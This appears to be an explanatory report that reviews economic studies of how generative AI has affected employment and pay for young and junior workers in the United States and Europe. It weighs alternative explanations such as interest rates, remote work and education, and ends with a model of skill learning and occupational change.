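Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to generative AI, and 43 were in the other three fifths. By June 2026, the more exposed group had shrunk by 11%, to about 51, and the less exposed group had grown by 10%, to about 47, so the total fell from 100 to 98. If the more exposed group had also grown by 10%, it would have had about 63 workers. The actual number was 12 workers, or 19%, lower, which is the study's headline figure. The people in each group change over time because workers are no longer counted once they turn 26.

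Older workers show no such gap. The table gives the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus the change in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026, for firms in the data since 2018:

| Age | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18 |
| 26–30 | −5 |
| 31–34 | −1 |
| 35–40 | 0 |
| 41–49 | +3 |
| 50 and over | −1 |

Only the figure for the youngest group is statistically significant.

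The gap for young workers has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study led with within-firm comparisons of workers, which showed a relative decline of 13% in data to July 2025. Those estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after the researchers improved their data processing, so the study now leads with the simpler comparison. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but their precision varies between samples.

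Most of the gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both fallen at all ages and levels of exposure. The drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, although it should have been smaller if firms had been dismissing young workers because of AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

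Employment growth for young workers was weakest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Each standard deviation increase in automating use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25 and 4% lower growth at 26 to 30, with no significant difference for older workers. Complementary use had no clear association with employment growth for the young, but was associated with about 2% higher growth for workers in their forties. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because hiring that slowed for other reasons would not obviously vary with how people use a chatbot. However, the evidence relies on chat logs and shares their weaknesses.

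Base pay has changed much less than employment. Pay trends differ little by age or exposure, although the data exclude bonuses and company shares.

The totals combine occupations with different trends. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, the numbers of software developers and customer service representatives in their twenties have fallen, while the numbers of older ones have grown. Among stock clerks, who have low exposure to AI, the trend differs little by age. The youngest home health aides, whose work AI can do little of, have gained more jobs than older ones.

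Employment has fared worse for young women than for young men. In the most exposed fifth, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5% for men. But women's employment also grew more slowly than men's in the least exposed fifth, and the lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the occupations women work in. About 44% of women in the sample have jobs in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32% of men.

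Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell more in states where people use Claude more, and by about 19% in the states with the highest use. Those states may also have more of the technology and finance firms that cut back for other reasons.

### Firms that recruit people to install AI

The payroll records don't show which employers use AI. To identify them, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched almost 200 million job advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people who build generative AI into a firm's operations. They picked out advertisements with relevant keywords, then had a language model check whether each was for such a job. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one such advertisement. These adopters are 3.7% of the 281,000 firms in the data but have about 16% of the jobs.

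The researchers combined this with the LinkedIn résumés of 65 million American workers from 2015 to 2025, in which Revelio Labs labelled each position by seniority. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, after six quarters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015, with no break in the trend after 2022.

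A weak year for a whole firm could also reduce junior jobs, but comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter again gave a fall of about 9%. Adopters looked like other firms for the eight quarters before their first integrator advertisement. Their junior employment began to drop about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Juniors also lost more ground in highly exposed occupations than in others.

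As in the payroll data, the main reason was slower hiring. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms and slightly more were promoted, but neither change came close to offsetting the drop in new hires. Juniors from mid-ranking universities lost more than those from the most and least prestigious ones.

The method counts firms whose staff use chatbots without any formal project as non-adopters, which probably makes the estimate too small. The estimate could also be too large, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that had already decided to run with fewer, more senior staff might both advertise for an AI specialist and stop recruiting graduates. The data end in early 2025, so they reflect the effects of much weaker models than those in use now.

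These estimates, like the payroll figure, are relative. If an adopter turns down a graduate and a non-adopter hires them, the gap widens even though the economy has lost no junior job.

### Government records and surveys

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so it matters whether official data show the same pattern. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators count jobs, hires and departures by age, industry and state. They don't record occupations, so researchers score each industry by the occupations it employs. The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) estimated the fall in young workers' employment in exposed industries at 12.4% in data to mid-2025, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026).

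Meng and Chen extended the comparison to the end of 2025. In the 21 states with the longest records, employment changed as follows from the year before ChatGPT's release, after adjusting for the seasons:

| | Most exposed fifth of industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Young workers in exposed industries fell about 20% behind young workers elsewhere, while the older group fell about 5% behind. After adjusting for the older group's lag, the gap for young workers is 16%. This is close to the payroll figure, although the two estimates use different age groups and measures of exposure.

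To test whether chance could produce such a gap, Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels between industries. A gap this large almost never appeared when they shuffled labels across the whole economy, but one appeared about 12% of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what happened to entire sectors rather than to the exposed industries within them.

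Household surveys show a weaker signal, and it appears later. In the Current Population Survey, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 2% and not statistically significant up to June 2025, then about 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. Nearly two fifths of the 12% came from growth in the number of older workers in exposed occupations, while the number of young workers in them hardly changed. The gap also shrank to 2% and was no longer significant when Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

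The American Community Survey, a larger annual survey, also differs from the payroll records. In the survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced most of the difference to education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points.

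Part of the difference may arise because the Census Bureau revised its immigration estimates, which changed the weight each respondent gets. Without the weights, the survey's gap grows to 5 points. Even so, the 19% figure probably overstates the national gap. It is a better guide to white-collar industries.

The official records also don't clearly support the claim that slower hiring explains the gap, because the result depends on how short jobs are counted. A person who starts and leaves a job within the same quarter counts as both a hire and a departure. When Meng and Chen included these short jobs, departures accounted for about four fifths of the relative fall in young workers' employment. When they excluded them, hiring accounted for about three fifths. The second result matches the payroll and résumé studies, but the margins of error are wide, and the data can't show whether employers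 ended the short jobs or workers left them.

### Evidence from Europe

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a joint study by the French central bank and the business school HEC, covers more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap shrinks with age, from 20.8 percentage points in this group to 3.8 in an older group. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year.

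The French numbers look worse than the American ones, but they count new contracts, while the ADP figure counts people in jobs. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts also ended, and that total employment at firms that report using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. For example, a firm with 100 young employees might have 30 leave and 30 join each year. If 22 leave and 22 join instead, the firm hires eight fewer people, a drop of more than a quarter, but still has 100 young employees. Hiring may have fallen partly because fewer people left, which gave employers fewer posts to refill.

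France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, apparently mostly among young entrants. Industry output has kept rising in both countries, which is evidence against a slump in software demand as the cause, because a slump would normally have cut output too.

Swedish data covering every job in the country until June 2025 show a similar pattern to the French data. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI had cut the total number of jobs, but found that it had slowed hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work, according to ProMarket. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to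 the weaker economy. The Swedish researchers also point out that legal protection for long-serving staff could make employers adjust at the expense of young workers, with or without AI.

*Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) uses registers of Norway's whole population from 2015 to March 2025. Its estimates for young workers in exposed occupations are negative but small and statistically insignificant. As a check, Facius and Iacono repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT. For most age groups this gave larger estimates than the true date, so the method is probably picking up an older trend. Iacono nevertheless told AlphaGalileo that it is too early to tell, and that the data show signs of entry becoming harder.

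*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and a Danish study found no loss of early-career jobs specific to workplaces that use AI. Meng and Chen cite work by Baird and colleagues that links adoption of GitHub Copilot in the United States to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the data cover different periods. The Norwegian data end in March 2025, when the main US household survey also showed no gap. Newer Nordic data could therefore look different.

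### What else could explain the gap

It is well established that employment of young Americans in AI-exposed occupations has fallen relative to that of older workers since 2022, and that the gap has widened. How much of the gap AI caused is not established, because exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways, such as employing more graduates, paying more and allowing more remote work.

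*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) and *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) both found that AI-exposed jobs had begun to fall behind other jobs before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the same in their data. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It peaked in mid-2020 and has since dropped by about 30 points.

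They reply that the first 13 points of the decline only undid the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. If nothing else had been going on, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years and took the gap 17 points below its 2018 and 2019 level.

That is a reasonable argument for a lasting cause, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT changed the trend. The relative decline was about 5 points a year both before and after November 2022.

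Iscenko and Curto Millet raise higher interest rates as another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied with estimates of how much employment in each occupation has reacted to interest rates in the past. The most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and accounting for interest rates does not change the gap. However, those estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

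The gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is harder to blame on rates. Tucker also found that rates explain little. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior jobs at adopting firms react differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates because their measure of exposure to rates was too weak.

A general freeze in hiring could also hurt young people in exposed jobs most, since many of them enter work only after a degree and depend on new openings. In the official records, Meng and Chen found gaps of 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around that of 2008, similar to the recent 16%, though chatbots didn't cause the earlier ones. But in both earlier periods, employment of workers aged 35 to 44 in exposed industries also fell by about 7%, whereas this time it rose slightly. In the payroll data,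 a similar gap appears in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which a freeze on graduate hiring can't explain.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it is premature to blame AI for weaker junior hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI also moved to remote work after the pandemic. Remote work may make beginners less attractive to employers, presumably because they are harder to train and supervise from a distance. In their data, which cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring is much weaker after allowing for remote work.

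Using ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeepers. Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age, which may account for some of the disagreement.

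Allowing for education makes the most difference. The table shows the gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −19 |
| Interest rates | −18 | −17 |
| Remote work, from job advertisements | −15 | −19 |
| Whether the job can be done at home | −17 | −17 |
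| Share of graduates | −9 | −6 |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote work together | −8 | −5 |

The estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero at the 5% level. One interpretation is that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. The other is that AI replaces what graduates learn at university, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

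The data can't show how much of the fall in young workers' employment is due to AI, partly because the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to employ more graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35% graduates, so researchers can't compare highly exposed graduate jobs with unexposed ones. Where graduates make up less than 30% of workers, the most exposed occupations lost young workers and the least exposed gained them, so worse university education can't be the whole explanation. Where graduates make up more than 70%, employment declined overall, with little difference by exposure.

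### Did firms cut junior hiring before AI could do the work?

Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT's release. New technology rarely changes employment that fast, so the timing weakens the case that AI simply took over juniors' tasks.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on their expectations of AI. Dismissing people is costly, so a firm that expects to need fewer juniors in two years has a reason to stop recruiting them now. Companies began mentioning AI more often in calls with investors at the end of 2022, and some prominent ones publicly linked hiring changes to AI in early 2023. The researchers could not test this explanation directly.

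In a survey of managers reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 63% expected AI to have no effect on their entry-level hiring over the next two years. Another 31.3% expected it to reduce that hiring, and 5.5% expected an increase.

Causes other than AI probably explain the early job losses in exposed occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. When the payroll researchers allow for the widest range of other influences, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The evidence that AI is responsible is therefore stronger for the widening since 2024 than for the first year after ChatGPT.

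If expectations about AI drove some of the fall, it could reverse once firms find that they overestimated AI and are short of people with a few years' experience. The payroll data showed no sign of a reversal by June 2026. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was still falling, and over the previous year it had dropped by 5.4% for women and 3.1% for men.

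## What has happened to pay in exposed occupations

Base pay has changed little in the payroll records that show fewer young Americans in exposed occupations. Researchers studying pay directly have found no change in Denmark, and both gains and losses in the United States. They mostly measured the pay of different groups of people, so more than one of these findings can be right.

### Danish chatbot users and their colleagues

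Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) have the most direct evidence because they know which workers use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed Danish occupations, including accountants, customer support specialists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered at the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

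Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the earnings of chatbot users and non-users have moved together, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Users earned more than non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, by about 9% where the employer encouraged AI use and 4% where it didn't. Earnings records for the same people show that these gaps existed before ChatGPT.

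They also found no effect among daily users or people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day. No single occupation showed a significant change, though those estimates are less precise. The results were similar for software developers, who negotiate their pay individually, and teachers, whose pay is set by collective agreements. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

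AI did change the work itself. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots at workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training, compared with about 17% at workplaces that had them. Around two fifths of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, and a third involved checking AI's output or its compliance with rules. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten had new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

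Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, they worked more hours in their latest occupation than non-users did in theirs, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. The link was strongest in IT support and absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of prior education. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed Danes, and about 3 of those points came from moving into better-paid occupations. The 12 points probably overstate AI's effect, because most of the comparison group did not switch and people often get a raise when they change jobs. Some switchers may also have started using chatbots because they were new to the work. Too few people switched to change average earnings.

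Comparing users with non-users would miss any change in pay that affected a whole occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore checked the 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings, which remained stable at about 20%. This check is fairly insensitive, because a 5% fall in pay across all 11 would lower the share only to about 19.2%.

### Pay growth and the experience premium

Davis (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared 205 occupations in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* and found no relationship between their exposure to AI and their pay growth since autumn 2022.

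Davis then allowed the relationship to vary with the experience premium, the percentage gap between experienced and entry-level pay in an occupation. The median premium is 40%. It is below 10% for fast-food cooks, ticket agents and dry cleaners, and above 100% for lawyers, insurance underwriters, credit analysts and marketing specialists. He reasons that a high premium is a sign of tacit knowledge, which AI complements, while a low one means that AI can replace experienced workers as easily as beginners.

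| Experience premium | Pay growth with one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 |
| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.2 |

The method assumes that the effect of exposure changes linearly with the experience premium, so these figures imply that exposure starts to go with faster pay growth at a premium of just under 50%. In the invented town, experienced bookkeepers earned $28 an hour and juniors $18, a premium of 56%, so exposure should have made almost no difference to their pay growth.

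The effects are small, and only the effect at a premium of zero is clearly different from zero. The evidence for that effect is limited because occupations with low premiums also tend to have low exposure.

Changes in who works in an occupation could also produce some of this pattern. Suppose juniors fall from 20% to 18% of an occupation's workers and nobody's pay changes. Average pay rises by 1.1% if experienced workers earn twice as much as juniors, but by only 0.2% if they earn a tenth more. So if employers in exposed occupations hire fewer juniors, average pay will grow faster where the experience premium is high, even if AI has not made anyone's experience more valuable.

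### A study that finds gains

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ChatGPT raised average earnings in exposed occupations by $89 a week, in 2010 prices, and hardly changed unemployment. It uses the Current Population Survey up to August 2025 and counts an occupation as exposed if the share of its tasks that appeared in people's requests to Claude was above the median. It compares each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed ones whose earnings had followed a similar path before ChatGPT.

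A change in how the survey records high pay probably inflates this estimate. Until March 2023, the survey recorded anyone earning more than $2,884.61 a week, about $150,000 a year, as earning that amount. The Census Bureau then began replacing this fixed cap with the average pay of the top 3% of earners, which is higher, and finished the change in 2024. According to *Practice Makes Perfect*, 12.4% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations were at the cap before ChatGPT's release, compared with 0.5% in the least exposed quarter.

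If the new rule raised these workers' recorded pay by an average of $1,000 a week, recorded average weekly pay would rise by $124 in the most exposed quarter and $5 in the least exposed, even if nobody's actual pay rose. The exposed group that Chen and colleagues use is broader, so the distortion there would be smaller. But the gap they found opened mainly in 2024 and 2025, after the rule changed, and they mention the change but describe no correction for it.

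Weekly earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and $60 in the other half, but the more exposed occupations already paid much more. If workers in the more exposed half initially earned 1.75 times as much as the others, both groups would have had the same percentage raise.

### Studies that find losses

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, studied American industries that depend heavily on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. They first used official statistics to compare occupations within the same industry. After adjusting for inflation and remote work, they found that median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure fell by 4.9% between 2022 and 2025 relative to pay in one at the 10th. They detected no change in employment.

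They then used Revelio Labs' résumés and job advertisements up to June 2026 to compare occupations within the same firm. By 2026 the same difference in exposure was associated with an 8.7% fall in advertised pay and a 10.8% fall in the starting pay of new jobs. Starting pay fell by about 7.5% for junior jobs and 3.2% for mid-level ones, and did not change significantly for senior ones. It fell at least as much for juniors over 40 as for those in their twenties, so rank seems to matter more than age.

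The overall fall of 10.8% is larger than the fall at any of the three levels. Pay changes within levels can't explain this on their own, so the mix of new jobs may have shifted, or the separate estimates may cover different sets of jobs. Either way, the figures by level are probably a better guide to how pay changed for a given kind of job.

The size of the effect on pay also depends on how Azar and colleagues weight the data. In the official statistics, their preferred method gives an average fall of 4.6% since 2022. Without the weights that make more and less exposed occupations comparable, the fall is about 1.3%. The estimated effect was negative in every check they ran.

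Starting pay is also partly an estimate. Revelio takes some salaries from advertisements, visa applications and websites where people report their pay, and predicts the rest from details such as job title, employer and location. If advertised pay falls, the predictions may fall with it, so the results for advertised and starting pay are not fully independent. An earlier version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared more exposed firms with less exposed ones and put the fall at 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level workers. The loss for juniors therefore held up better than the loss for mid-level workers when the method changed.

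Azar and colleagues suggest that pay could fall without job losses because workers had fewer offers from other employers. Moves from one job straight to another fell by more than a quarter in highly exposed work relative to less exposed work, while moves out of employment hardly changed. Workers' decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay, which lets employers offer less. In the most exposed fifth, 1% higher advertised pay reduced departures by about 5% before ChatGPT's release and by about 3% afterward.

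*Practice Makes Perfect*, by Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, also finds losses. It uses the same household survey as Chen and colleagues but treats capped pay as a minimum instead of an exact figure. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed quarter of occupations. By June 2026 this had fallen to about 6.9%, while it stayed at 1.7% in the least exposed quarter. The estimated fall was smaller when they treated the new recorded values as exact.

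An extra year of experience became worth about 0.26 percentage points more to someone three years into a career, and 0.12 points less to someone 25 years in. A graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earns about 3% less than if their pay had followed the comparison group's. Adding up the estimates year by year gives a loss of about 6% for a graduate just starting out, and nearly as much for one with 35 years' experience. These last two figures are less certain than the 3% because they depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating pay to experience.

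Official records of new hires also suggest a fall in pay, but less clearly. Meng and Chen estimate that the starting earnings of people aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell by 2.7% relative to older hires and other industries. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a slight rise.

The largest estimate comes from China. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links 17.5% lower pay in 2023 to one additional standard deviation of AI exposure in a neighbourhood. The 2024 estimate is about 10% and no longer statistically significant. Pay can fall in a neighbourhood with many software and finance firms for reasons unrelated to AI, so this figure is weak evidence about occupations.

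### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Whose pay | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users against non-users in the same occupation | To December 2024 | No effect above 2% |
| Davis | Average pay in 205 US occupations | From autumn 2022, published February 2026 | No overall link with exposure |
| Chen and colleagues | Average weekly earnings in US occupations | To August 2025 | $89 a week higher |
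| Azar and colleagues, official data | US workers in the same industry | To 2025 | 4.9% lower |
| Azar and colleagues, Revelio data | People starting new jobs in the same US firm | To June 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| *Practice Makes Perfect* | US graduates with 15 years' experience | To June 2026 | About 3% lower |

Part of the disagreement arises because some studies compare industries and others compare occupations. Davis reports that average weekly pay in computer systems design rose by 16.7% after autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally. That industry also lost 5% of its jobs. If the people who left had earned half the average, their departure would have raised average pay by 2.6%, so most of the increase must have another cause. Pay may have risen for software workers in general. Azar and colleagues compare occupations within an industry, so a raise that everyone in software got does not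 affect their estimate, but it does make exposed occupations look better off in an economy-wide comparison.

Pay also adjusts more slowly for existing staff than for new hires. IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), an article from the business school where Azar and Giné work, gives this as the reason pay has fallen more in new jobs than in the official statistics. Suppose a firm replaces 16% of its staff each year, roughly the rate in the Revelio data before ChatGPT, and pays each new hire 10% less. After three years, about 40% of the staff earn the lower rate and average pay has fallen by 4%, even though nobody who stayed has taken a pay cut.

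Because the Danish study follows the same people over time, changes in the workforce can't distort its pay estimates. But it surveyed people who had jobs, so it can't show what happened to graduates who weren't hired. Slow pay setting only partly explains its result, since most workers in these occupations negotiate pay every year, and occupations with flexible pay showed no more change than the others.

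The Danish records also end in December 2024. In the Revelio data, the fall in starting pay averaged 5.8% over the period since ChatGPT's release but reached 10.8% in 2026, so a study that stopped two years earlier would have found a smaller effect. The effect didn't grow as steadily in the official American statistics, where the estimated fall was 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025.

### How large an effect the null results allow

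A result of "no significant effect" can mean that AI did very little or that the data were too noisy to show its effect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, worked out how large an effect on employment, rather than pay, is consistent with such results.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. By their account, each hour of use saved a little over 20 minutes. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, an occupation whose workers used AI for 10% of their hours would lose about 3.5% of its jobs.

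Meng and Chen then re-estimated two comparisons in which other researchers had found no clear fall in employment. In the first, originally made by the Budget Lab at Yale, the estimate is consistent with an employment loss of up to 0.39 for each unit of working time spent with AI. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, the loss would be 0.36. The corresponding figures for the second comparison are 0.45 and 0.35. Neither result therefore rules out that employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours AI saved. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure, which nobody has confirmed.

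Using Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career workers at workplaces that encouraged AI, compared with other workplaces. According to Meng and Chen, this implies that employers turned at most about 36% of the time saved into lost jobs for young workers, if the additional AI users at those workplaces saved as much time as other users.

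Danish users reported saving about 3% of their working time. If employers had passed all of that gain on as pay, users' earnings would have risen by about 3%, which the data rule out. But the study could have missed a raise of up to 2%, about two thirds of the gain, or a pay cut of the same size.

The 10.8% fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues estimate looks large next to time savings of a few percent. Exposed office workers probably save more time than the average worker, but perhaps not enough to explain the fall. Employers may have lowered offers because they expect AI to do much more in the next few years, or the weak market for office workers after the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the fall.

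## Earnings over a working life: learning, changing occupation and the cost of adopting AI

Most pay studies compare what people earn in the same month or year, but a job also affects what a worker can earn later. Suppose a school-leaver in the invented town can pack boxes for $20 an hour, or start as a junior bookkeeper on $18 and move up to $28 after four years. At 2,000 hours a year, the bookkeeper earns $16,000 less than the packer over the first four years and makes up the difference in the fifth. If AI halved her chance of promotion, her pay this year would stay the same, but the job would be worth much less to her.

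Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Career Values for Labor Markets*, use the term "career value" for the long-run earnings from a job and the jobs it leads to. Career values in the United States stagnated between 2000 and 2016 even though wages grew, because people moved up less often. According to Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Americans became less likely to change occupation over roughly the same period, and moves into better-paid occupations fell most. Industrial robots caused part of the decline. Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation doesn't just cut jobs, it slows career progression* reports that robots hurt career prospects most for people with six to 20 years' experience, and that a degree gave no protection.

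### A model in which people learn and move

Althoff and Reichardt built a model that follows workers from age 25 to 64. Each worker has a level of manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skill, and each task requires some level of each. Someone who falls short can still do the task, but less productively. Her productivity is

$$f = \prod_s h_s^{\omega_s}\, e^{-\eta \min(h_s - r_s,\,0)^2},$$

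where $h_s$ is her level of skill $s$ and $r_s$ the level the task requires, both on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7. The parameter $\omega_s$ measures how much the skill helps in any task, and $\eta$, estimated at 0.044, measures the cost of falling short.

In the model, a clerk who is one point short in one skill loses 4.3% of her output on that task, and a clerk two points short loses 16%. If AI simplifies the task by lowering the requirement by a point, the first clerk's output rises by 4.5% and the second's by 14%, while a fully qualified colleague gains nothing, so pay gaps narrow.

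In the model, workers learn from tasks that require more skill than they have. If the gap between the requirement and the worker's skill is $g$, each task adds $\ell g e^{-\lambda g}$ to her skill in a year, where $\ell$ is the share of her time she spends on it. Learning increases with the gap up to a point, then shrinks as the task becomes too hard. People who did well in an aptitude test have a lower $\lambda$. The gap at which the top quarter learn most is about 31% wider than it is for the bottom quarter, and they learn 31% more at that gap than the bottom quarter do at theirs. Employers assign tasks to maximise profit and ignore what workers learn. When AI makes a task easy, the worker usually learns less from it.

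In the model, changing occupation is as bad for a worker as losing 29% of a year's pay, and workers give each year 78% as much weight as the one before. A young worker therefore needs a permanent raise of about 8% to make a move worthwhile, leaving aside anything she would learn in the new job. Someone with five years of work left needs about 11%, and someone in her last year of work needs 40%.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model on the same 1979 survey that Freund and Mann used, adding the respondents' aptitude scores and following their jobs up to 2022. In the model, 86% of workers stay in the same occupational group from one year to the next, close to the actual 90%. The model is much worse at predicting where the others go, with a correlation of only 0.20 between predicted and actual moves across the 93 groups.

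### What happens with moderate AI progress

Althoff and Reichardt had language models rate how AI could affect each task if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of the time an average task takes and does 22% of tasks on its own. It also lowers the skill a task requires, most often by one point out of seven. They assume that AI does the automated tasks 27% more cheaply than people.

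Once the economy has fully adjusted, average pay is 28% higher than it would be without AI. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%, from 2.96 to about 2.25 in the model. The ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if it progresses rapidly. Low earners gain most, and people at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing.

| What AI does | Average pay | Pay gaps |
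|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | +22% | Little change |
| Automation only | +8% | Little change |
| Simplification only | −3% | Much narrower |
| All three | +28% | 24% narrower |

Simplification lowers average pay because people learn less. Average levels of all five skills fall, and verbal skill falls most, from 3.58 to 3.34.

Althoff and Reichardt measure welfare gains as the permanent raise a worker would need, in a world without AI, to be as well off as she is with it. For people already working when AI arrives, the gain is between 15% and 45%, after accounting for the cost of changing occupation. The least skilled gain most. Gains vary most among older workers, because some happen to have the right skills and others have little time left to recover the cost of a move. People who start work after the economy has adjusted gain 37% on average.

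That 37% is larger than the 28% rise in average pay because an extra dollar matters more to someone who earns less. If two people earn $15 and $60 an hour, and AI raises their pay by 50% and 10% respectively, their average pay rises by 18%. The welfare measure weights their percentage gains equally, so it rises by 28%.

Total pay (the number of workers times their average pay) rises by about 50% in construction and in building maintenance. It falls in office and administrative support and in business and financial operations. Among the detailed groups, financial clerks, such as bookkeepers, do worst. The number of jobs for management analysts and similar specialists falls by 3%, and their pay does not grow. Telemarketers are among the biggest losers because AI can do all 12 of their tasks.

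Architecture and engineering are among the fields that gain the most workers, but simplification lowers average pay there. The number of building cleaners falls, while their pay rises the most.

Althoff and Reichardt compare their model with what happened to radiologists. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within five years. Between 2016 and 2024, their number grew by 23%, against 10% for all workers, while their pay grew more slowly than average. The model predicts the same pattern for the broader group of health practitioners who diagnose and treat patients, with jobs growing by 11% and pay growing slightly more slowly than average. This match gives the model some support, but radiologists are only one occupation, and most of those years came before generative AI.

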